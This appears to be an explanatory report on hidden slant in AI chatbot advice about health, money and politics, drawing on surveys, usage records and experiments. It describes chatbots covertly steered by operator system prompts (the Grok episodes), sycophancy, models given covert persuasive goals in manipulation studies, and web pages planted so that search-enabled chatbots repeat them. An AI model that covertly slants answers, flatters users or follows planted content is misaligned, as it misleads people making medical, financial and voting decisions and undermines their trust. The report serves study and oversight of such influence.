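# Hidden influence on people who take AI advice about health, money and politics

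## What hidden influence in AI advice is and how exposure to it is defined

People ask AI chatbots what a symptom means, where to put their savings and whom to vote for. An answer can lean towards one option, and someone who reads only that answer usually has nothing to compare it with. Hidden influence is a change in what a person believes or does, caused by a lean in an AI answer that the person doesn't notice. Slant is a systematic lean in answers towards one option, product, party or view, whatever its cause. Steering is slant that someone has deliberately instructed or trained the AI to produce.

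In the best-known case of steering, the influence did not stay hidden. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reported such replies to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial" and then discussed farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and that the user normally does not see. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

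Golbeck inferred that the chatbot had been given an instruction because its replies kept making nearly identical points, while chatbot output normally varies. She also thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the reply to appear far more often than intended. Without that mistake, only people who asked about South Africa would have seen it. They would have read that the claim was controversial, that "some argue" white farmers face targeted violence, and what evidence those people point to. The answer would have looked fairly careful, and probably nobody would have posted a screenshot of it.

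Some of xAI's later changes were closer to this. In July 2025 the company told Grok to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon complained of a tilt to the right, and that Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another case, in which a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and promised a fix by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's. A person who asked that question only once, before or after the fix, got a direct answer and no sign that Grok gave a different one at another time.

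### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The terms for this kind of influence are used loosely, and the differences between them affect what a study can claim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the benign form, the persuader is open about their goal and uses sound facts and reasons, and the person changes their mind only if the case survives their own scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief.

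Suppose an AI adviser's operator wants it to sell Fund A. If the adviser tells the user this and sets out the fees and past returns, it is using rational persuasion. If it invents a deadline to hurry the user, that is manipulation, and also deception because the deadline is false. A case that is harder to classify is an adviser that gives three true points in favour of Fund A but leaves out the high fee and its instructions. Everything it says is accurate, but this cannot count as rational persuasion because the goal is concealed. Akbulut and colleagues set up something similar in their experiments by giving a model a covert goal while telling it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

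Hidden influence overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing. A chatbot may favour Fund A only because its training text mentioned that fund more often. This is not manipulation under a definition that requires deliberate subversion, but it can still influence people who never notice the bias.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. Any attempt at manipulation causes process harm, because it fails to respect the target's own deliberation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the change goes against the target's interests. European law applies mainly to outcomes. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts behaviour, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and if the resulting decision causes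 or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these conditions in February 2025. They are broad on intent, since a harmful effect is enough even if no human meant the system to manipulate, but much narrower on harm. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the effect on individuals must still be material and significant in each case. Slanted advice that costs each of a million savers a few euros would therefore probably escape the ban. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure smaller harms partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society. The amending regulation of July 2026, published by the Council of the EU (2026), added two bans on sexual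 imagery to Article 5 and left the manipulation ban unchanged.

### Undetectable to whom?

Writers on this subject often call AI influence "undetectable", which can mean at least three things.

Hidden influence can mean that the user does not notice that a single answer is slanted. Readers see only the finished text, not the sources, options or caveats that a different answer would have contained. Researchers test this by questioning people afterwards. The detection rate is the share who noticed that an AI was steering them, or who can say towards what.

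Influence can also be hidden in the sense that a lean shows only when someone compares many answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* describes such a comparison. Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the mid-May prompt, Grok declined to answer because of a lack of neutral statistics; under an early July prompt, it pointed to the left. According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

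The test is good evidence that instructions changed the answers, because the reporters varied the instructions themselves, but it is no evidence that any reader changed their mind. The comparison also depends on answer consistency, which is how much the substance of an AI's answer stays the same when a question is repeated, reworded or asked by someone else. If answers already vary between attempts, a single before-and-after pair shows very little about the effect of the instructions.

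Finally, a lean can be invisible to anyone without access to the system. The Times could recreate old versions of Grok because xAI began publishing its system prompts after the May episode. In July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems. Anthropic published those for Claude's website and mobile apps, but not for the interface other companies use to access the model. Published prompts can also be incomplete. When xAI explained a run of antisemitic replies that same month, it blamed a line of the system prompt that the programmer Simon Willison could not find in the published history. A slant that comes from training would not appear in the system prompt at all. Outsiders can still collect answers and show that they lean, but they will struggle to tell whether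 anyone intended the slant.

### Where slant comes from

Slant can enter during training without anyone intending it. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a large body of text. If that text praises one brand more often, or treats one policy as common sense, the model's answers tend to do the same. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of which answers are better, which brings in those people's tastes. This stage can encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. The Commission's guidelines note that a system may learn manipulative techniques in the same way, because its data contain many examples of them or because they earn good ratings. Developers can also choose the texts or ratings with a result in mind, which counts as steering.

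Operators' instructions are quicker and cheaper to change. The operator may be the model's developer, or a bank or pharmacy that rents a model from someone else. In every conversation, the model processes the operator's system prompt together with the user's question, so one new sentence in the prompt can affect every answer afterwards. The person who writes that sentence may not intend the slant that results. One instruction that xAI published in May 2025 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The instruction doesn't specify a party or a conclusion, and its effect on an answer about vaccines or pensions is hard to guess in advance. Even operators who want a particular slant seem to have only partial control over it, judging by the third of Grok's answers that moved in the opposite direction.

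Paid placement always involves intent because there is a contract. A seller pays the operator, the operator's software matches the seller to a question, and the product appears either beside the answer under a label or inside it as one of the recommendations. The influence is hidden if payment changes which products the answer recommends, or their order, without a label that people actually read. Recital 29, in the preamble to the AI Act, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

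Outsiders can slant a chatbot's answers without access to the system itself. A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a query, fetches some pages and writes its answer from them, so whoever writes those pages can influence the answer. Political operatives call this answer-engine optimisation, after the older practice of trying to raise a page's ranking on Google. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, spoke to more than a dozen strategists about six months before the US elections of November 2026. American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that collects damaging material on Republican candidates, had begun publishing its research in a form that chatbots can easily find. Most other groups had not started. "Nobody has written that playbook yet," American Bridge's president, Pat Dennis, told NOTUS. The people who plant such pages intend to influence the answers, but the chatbot's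 operator may not know about it, and AI companies say they train their models to resist such attempts. It is unclear whether the practice changed many answers, since the only people who say it works are the ones doing it.

Lastly, the system may adapt to the person asking. When NOTUS asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, ChatGPT gave both the critics' and the supporters' arguments. When asked whether moderate Republicans should support Cooper, ChatGPT called him "a poor fit" for them. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the second question called for a judgement from a particular point of view. But with personalisation, which means adapting answers to what the system has stored or inferred about the user, a point of view can affect the answer without the user stating it. The system gives the model a few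 facts from earlier conversations along with the new question, so two people who type the same words can get different advice. This can happen without anyone intending a slant, and an auditor with a fresh account may never see it.

### The parts of exposure

Exposure is how many people receive slanted answers on decisions they face, how often they receive them, and how strong the slant is. It includes slant from every source, accidental or deliberate. Calculating influence from exposure also requires the share of people who act on a slanted answer when they would otherwise have done something else.

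The split resembles one that political scientists use for campaign messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They argue that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance, by paying people to sit through the message. Campaigns spend heavily on getting voters to pay attention. A chatbot giving advice gets attention more easily, because the user arrives with a question and wants an answer, but it can influence the user only on subjects that come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that many users of a covertly persuasive chatbot never reached the subject on which it was meant to persuade them.

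| Part | Evidence that measures it | Where that evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | Surveys; companies' usage records | Surveys rely on memory, and records show the question but rarely the decision |
| Share of answers that lean | Audits that put many questions to a system | The auditor's questions may differ from those users ask |
| Strength of the lean | Audits with a yardstick, such as a clinical guideline or the same model without the operator's instructions | Many political questions have no agreed neutral answer |
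| Share of people who act | Experiments, in a survey or in everyday use | Participants are often paid, and the choices may cost them little |

Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot where to put their savings, 10% of the answers are slanted towards a particular fund, and 5% of the people who read a slanted answer buy that fund when they otherwise would not have. The slant then leads 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5,000 people a year to buy the fund. The calculation has no separate number for the strength of the slant because the 5% already reflects it. A stronger slant should influence more readers, up to the point where they notice it.

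Errors in the three figures also multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could lie anywhere between 625 and 40,000. The calculation also assumes that people who receive leaning answers are as easily influenced as the people in the experiment. If those who know least about investing both ask more often and follow advice more readily, multiplying averages will underestimate the total.

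### How experiments express an effect

An experiment is most needed to measure the share of people who act on the advice, because people who follow a chatbot's advice may differ in many ways from people who do not. Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to advisers. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference afterwards comes from the adviser or from chance.

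Say that 200 people are choosing a fund. A computer picks 100 of them to consult a neutral AI adviser, and the other 100 consult one instructed to favour Fund A. In the neutral group 30 people choose Fund A; in the steered group 42 do. The effect is 12 percentage points (42 per cent minus 30 per cent). It is also a 40 per cent rise on the original 30, and news reports sometimes confuse the two figures. With groups this small, luck alone could produce such a gap. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that contains the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated studies. Here it runs from about −1 to 25 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 8 to 16.

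If some people in the steered group never open the chat, researchers usually count them anyway. They are then measuring the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone not assigned, whether or not the treatment reached them. This effect depends on both how many people the treatment reaches and how much it changes them. If an answer that leans one way moves its readers by 12 points but reaches only half of the group, the intention-to-treat effect is about 6 points.

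Opinions are harder to count than purchases, so researchers ask for ratings on a scale and report the change in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and the steered group ends up 5 points higher, the effect is 0.2 SD. In a study by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When they treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The size of that shift depends on how many people were already close to the line between yes and no, so the same 0.36 SD would change far fewer votes on an issue where most people had settled firmly on one side.

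## Surveys and usage records of who asks AI for advice

About half of American adults use AI chatbots. In February 2026 Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Pew got 33% in August 2024 with a looser question, whether people had ever used one, so use has probably grown more than these figures show. The number of users who ask about health, money or politics is harder to estimate, because a small change in the question can double the answer.

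### Health and money

In the February survey, 20% of adults said they use chatbots "to get medical advice". On 22–28 June, Pew gave 3,488 adults a list of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% chose at least one, and 25% said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Some of the difference between 20% and 34% could be growth over four months, but most of it probably comes from the list. A person who pastes in a lab result may not think of that as getting medical advice, and a list of eight reasons gives people more chances to say yes.

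Fifteen percent of adults use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. This reason is less common but more relevant to hidden influence, because a slanted answer could change what someone does the same day. Low cost was a reason for 22%, and 18% ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing, so some of these people may never get a second opinion. Nearly all people who use chatbots for health information called it at least somewhat helpful, but this is weak evidence of quality because someone who doesn't notice a slant has no reason to rate the answer lower.

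None of the nine uses that Pew listed in February was about money, so figures on financial advice have to come from usage records. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An AI classifier then picked out about 38,000 conversations (6%) in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness and 11% about personal finance. That is about 1.6% (0.06 × 0.27) and 0.7% (0.06 × 0.11) of the 639,000 conversations.

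Both figures leave out a lot of advice that could be slanted, because Anthropic excluded requests for objective information. "Should I move my pension into an index fund?" would count as guidance. "Which index funds have the lowest fees?" probably would not, although an answer that omits the cheapest fund could redirect the same savings. A sample that includes the US tax deadline may also overstate how often people ask about money during the rest of the year. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis of usage data that Anthropic publishes, found that taxes were the subject of 0.34% of conversations in April and 0.14% in May.

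Anthropic also used another Claude model to grade the answers for sycophancy. It classed 9% of guidance conversations as sycophantic, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. This is some evidence of slant in everyday use, though a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

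The transcripts rarely show what people did next. In 22% of cases, people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, such as from family or professionals. Others told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### Why surveys on politics give 8% and 40%

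Estimates for politics are even further apart. Pew surveyed 5,273 US adults on 12–18 October 2026, two to three weeks before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections, which would be more than 20 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic non-profit, and the Carter Center estimated 40% in the same year. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites both figures and attributes the difference to how pollsters ask.

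Pew's question was in the present tense and covered one set of elections, so it left out people who had asked ChatGPT about tariffs in the spring and people who would first ask about a candidate on the morning of 3 November. A broader question produces a much larger number. In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight found that roughly 56% of 1,000 US adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). Up to 44% therefore do so at least occasionally, which is close to the NCoC's 40%. The NCoC figure most likely also includes people who did this once or twice.

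Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on whether rare use counts. In August 2025 Pew Research Center found that 2% of US adults often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The total is 9% without the "rarely" group and 25% with it. In February 2026 Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever get news from chatbots. Those who said yes made up 13% of adults, even though chatbot use had been growing. Apparently many people who rarely do something answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about it.

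*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 Change Research poll in which 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. That is nearly twice Pew's October figure, but registered voters care more about elections than the average adult, and people don't always do what they plan.

The right figure for estimating exposure depends on the slant. If a chatbot favours one party's Senate candidates, the slant mainly reaches people who ask about those candidates, so 8% is the better starting point. A slant on immigration or the economy could reach many of the 40%, including those who weren't thinking about an election.

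The 8% use chatbots for quite different kinds of election information. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the detailed results, says that 76% of this group were looking for candidates' positions and 71% were checking claims they had come across. 40% were interested in suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which is about 3% of all adults. The group had only 427 respondents, so the margin of error on these shares is 5.7 points. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts refusals to join the panel and dropouts, was 3%. Pew weights its sample to match the population on age and other known characteristics, but if people who agree to join survey panels are more or less willing than others to use AI, weighting may not remove all of that bias.

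An older British survey found higher use. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election for *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. Among chatbot users, 32%, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had sought information directly relevant to their vote. The corresponding US figures from October 2026 are 15% of chatbot users and 8% of adults. The surveys differ in country, question and kind of election, so the lower US figures are not evidence of a decline.

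### AI summaries in search results

Surveys that ask only about chatbots can miss people who read AI answers in search results. Someone who types "Ohio Senate candidates" into Google may read an AI-written summary above the links, then truthfully tell a pollster that they haven't used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for election information. The same applies to a search about chest pain or savings accounts. These summaries can be slanted in all the ways a chatbot's answer can, and the reader may not have wanted an AI answer at all.

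*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using a chatbot. The true figure is probably higher, because some chatbot users will not read summaries. Pew did not ask what the summaries were about, so these numbers cannot be added to the figures for health or politics. As the 10% who were unsure suggest, people also cannot report reading AI text that they did not recognise as such, and better question wording won't fix this. Search companies could count how often a summary appears above a medical or political query, but chatbot companies' records do not include these searches.

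### Political questions in usage records

Usage records don't rely on people's memories, but whoever analyses them has to decide what counts as political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Even if the whole sample was American, 0.01% is just 25 conversations, so that figure could easily be off by a third.

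Free Systems found that "politics and public record" accounted for about half a per cent of US Claude conversations in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. This is close to Anthropic's 0.51% but doesn't confirm it, because the two analyses counted different things. The data that Free Systems used sort conversations by their primary subject, so an essay on immigration policy might count as homework. Anthropic's broad October category would include that essay, which is probably a large part of why its count of politics is more than ten times that of Free Systems.

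The two sources' figures are closer for advice. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations, or 0.015% of all conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation. This is the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's 0.01%, although political advice isn't always about voting.

| What the analysts counted | Period in 2026 | Share of US Claude conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics, policy or social issues | One week before mid-October | 5.75% | Anthropic |
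| Mainly about politics and public record | April–May | About 0.5% | Free Systems |
| Specifically about elections or voting | One week before mid-October | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| Political and ends in advice | April–May | About 0.015% | Calculated from Free Systems |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | One week before mid-October | About 0.01% | Anthropic |

Timing affects the measured share of conversations about politics as much as the choice of category does. Free Systems used state primary dates as a natural experiment, since they are set for reasons unrelated to how often people discuss politics with AI. In the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, the share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%. It barely moved in 22 states with later primaries. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of 210 topics rose more in the May-primary states relative to the others, so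 chance is an unlikely explanation.

The general election had a far larger effect. On Election Day, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share was about ten times that in the October sample. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. An average from a quiet week would miss many of these requests, which come from voters who often know little about the contest and have little to compare an answer with.

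### A share of conversations is not a share of people

The finding that 0.51% of conversations were about elections does not show what share of users asked about them. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign, for a total of 100,000, and that 400 of these conversations (0.4%) are about the election. Those 400 could come from 80 people (8% of users) having five each, or from 400 people (40% of users) having one each.

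The conversion needs two averages:

share of users who ask = share of conversations on the subject × (conversations per user ÷ conversations on the subject per user who asks)

With the invented numbers, this gives 0.4% × 100 ÷ 5 = 8%, or 0.4% × 100 ÷ 1 = 40%. Heavy use for other purposes lowers the share of conversations about politics even if people ask about politics just as often. This matters for Claude because business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business together make up over 18% of its US conversations. Claude's users are also a small and probably unusual group. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 6% of adults used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini.

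Anthropic's guidance study kept only one conversation per user, which stops the heaviest users from dominating the count. But the resulting 6% doesn't measure how many users seek guidance. If every user asked for guidance in six of every 100 conversations, picking one conversation at random from each user would also give about 6%.

The same distinction helps explain why two figures on voting advice differ. Pew found that 40% of people using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions on how to choose, while requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 2% of election conversations in Anthropic's October sample (0.01 ÷ 0.51). Someone who asks about polling hours, two candidates' records and a rumour, and then once for help choosing, belongs to Pew's 40% but adds only one such request to Anthropic's count. Pew's wording was also broader, since someone can ask how to weigh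 up candidates without asking for a name. The remaining difference could come from who uses Claude, or from people misremembering what they asked. A company could narrow down the cause by counting how many of its users asked for help with a vote at least once during the campaign.

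## Experiments on how people follow ordinary AI advice

Experiments can show what people decide after reading AI advice, which most usage records don't. The simplest experiments use an ordinary chatbot with no hidden goal and measure how much people change their decisions to match its advice. This matters because a slanted answer can only influence people who are willing to change their decisions in response to AI advice.

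### Measuring how far people move

Many advice experiments have the same structure: a person makes a first estimate, reads the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, reads advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula fails when the advice matches the first guess, because it divides by zero. It also gives erratic results when the two nearly match, so researchers often drop such cases or cap the weight at 1.

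*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 385 people in the UK. Each person read one of 27 patient cases and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting at home. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and chose again. Kopka and colleagues counted people as relying on the AI if they switched to its advice, and left out everyone whose first choice already matched it. Otherwise, people who already agreed with the AI would have looked as though it had influenced them.

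Neither measure shows whether following the advice was a mistake. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, especially when the person's own first judgement was right, so an experiment can detect it only if some of the advice is wrong. If a chatbot answers 20 questions correctly, a reader who checks every answer and a reader who checks none will both follow it 20 times. If the researchers replace five answers with wrong ones, the reader who checks should reject most of them, while the reader who doesn't will follow all five.

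Researchers can't ethically give dangerous advice to people who might act on it, so they tend to use sound advice when they study real decisions and imaginary patients when they test wrong advice. As a result, there is little direct evidence of over-reliance in decisions with real consequences.

Research from before chatbots gave mixed results on whether people listen to machines. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experiments found algorithm aversion, in which people relied less on an algorithm than on a human even when the algorithm performed better. Others found the opposite preference, called algorithm appreciation, or found that people resisted less when they kept some control over the final decision. When advice comes from other people, people usually move towards it but give too much weight to their own first judgement.

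Choi and colleagues also cite a more worrying 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues. People combined their own forecast with an algorithm's, but the weight they gave the algorithm depended only weakly on whether it was better informed than they were. If this holds for chatbots, people will give slanted advice nearly as much weight as sound advice.

### Personal advice from GPT-4o

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow AI advice in their own lives. They recruited 2,302 UK residents and randomly assigned most of them to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem. The rest talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice they received. In the hobby group, whose conversations also contained suggestions,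 59.5% said they had followed them.

The 75.6% is therefore weaker evidence of the power of AI advice than it first seems. Most people in both groups reported doing something GPT-4o had suggested, and some of them had probably planned to do it anyway. No group discussed a personal problem without getting advice, so the experiment can't show how many people would have done the same thing unprompted. The answers were also self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

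People were more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the advice did more than confirm what they had already decided to do.

More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when it was high-stakes, as did 62% of those who described their problem as very severe. Luettgau and colleagues read this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But almost all of the advice was sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced them before participants saw them. Following good advice about a serious problem is sensible, so these results don't show whether people trusted the chatbot appropriately or relied on it too much.

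Right after the conversation, people who got advice had slightly lower well-being than people who chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. In both groups, people who followed the suggestions they got reported larger improvements than people who didn't, perhaps simply because people who act on suggestions are more motivated to change things.

### Can people tell when medical advice is wrong?

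The study most relevant to over-trust in wrong medical advice comes mainly from the MIT Media Lab. Kopka and colleagues overstate its results when they cite it as finding that people often trust AI recommendations more than clinicians' even when the AI is demonstrably wrong.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and 44% of the answers fell into the "low accuracy" group. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for accurate AI answers, 4.06 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. Only the gap between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers was statistically significant. There were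 no significant differences in how likely people said they would be to follow the advice.

So people rated bad AI answers about the same as doctors' answers, not reliably better. This is still a problem if they rely on their own judgement to catch errors. The "low accuracy" label also covers a wide range, since an answer could get it if most of the physicians chose "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from clearer writing.

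GPT-3 is now very old, but Shekar and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to newer models because those still make mistakes. Their argument is reasonable when it comes to whether fluent wrong answers convince people, but newer models have probably changed how often people receive such answers.

Denecke and Gabarron got a more encouraging result in *But it sounded confident* (2026). They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 AI-written chatbot answers about five health complaints. Each complaint had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one.

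| Complaint | Share who judged each accurate answer to be accurate | Share who judged the inaccurate answer to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79%, 87% | 27% |
| Rash | 65%, 86% | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80%, 70% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 73%, 76% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 75%, 62% | 17% |

Overall, people accepted 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones. They were most likely to accept inaccurate answers about chest pain and headaches, which can be signs of an emergency. But each complaint had only one inaccurate answer, so the wording of those answers could explain the difference.

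The design probably made the errors easier to spot than they would be in everyday use. Everyone saw all 15 answers in the same order, and in the survey's numbering each inaccurate answer came after an accurate answer to the same complaint. A person at home with chest pain usually reads only one answer. Another limitation is that Denecke and Gabarron, not a clinician, decided which answers were accurate.

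The researchers also looked at tone and disclaimers. Participants thought the chatbot sounded confident whether its wording was firm or tentative, and tone made little difference to how they responded. Disclaimers such as a reminder to consult a doctor had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so the study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. At most, it gives no reason to expect a disclaimer to protect people from wrong advice.

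People also judge advice by who they think wrote it and by whether it sounds right. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults conversations between a fictional patient and an adviser, who was randomly described as a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found advice more credible when they believed it came from the human nurse. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more, even though the counterintuitive advice was also accurate. One piece of counterintuitive advice recommended treatment for acid reflux because the patient's chest discomfort was unlikely to be a heart attack.

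This seems to conflict with the finding that people were more likely to follow surprising advice from GPT-4o. The subject may explain the difference, since people can welcome a surprising suggestion about their career but see a surprising response to chest pain as an error. If people check medical advice mainly against their expectations, they will have trouble noticing a slant that agrees with those expectations.

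### Using a chatbot to judge symptoms

Getting a useful answer from a chatbot is harder than reading one that has already been written. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems at home. In one description, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

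When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, that would mean about 47% of the control group did. The chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which people got right 43% of the time overall.

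Most of the medical knowledge was lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones. On average they suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from the chatbot's suggestions.

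This failure differs from over-reliance because many people received correct information and didn't use it, while others received bad advice and had no way to tell it was bad. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

All three models are well behind those that people use at the end of 2026. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers mentions the common objection that AI moves faster than academic publishing. The objection is fair, but more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, because these models already recognised nearly all of the conditions. Newer models would have to be better at asking for missing details and giving one clear recommendation. They may well be, but finding out requires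 another test with people.

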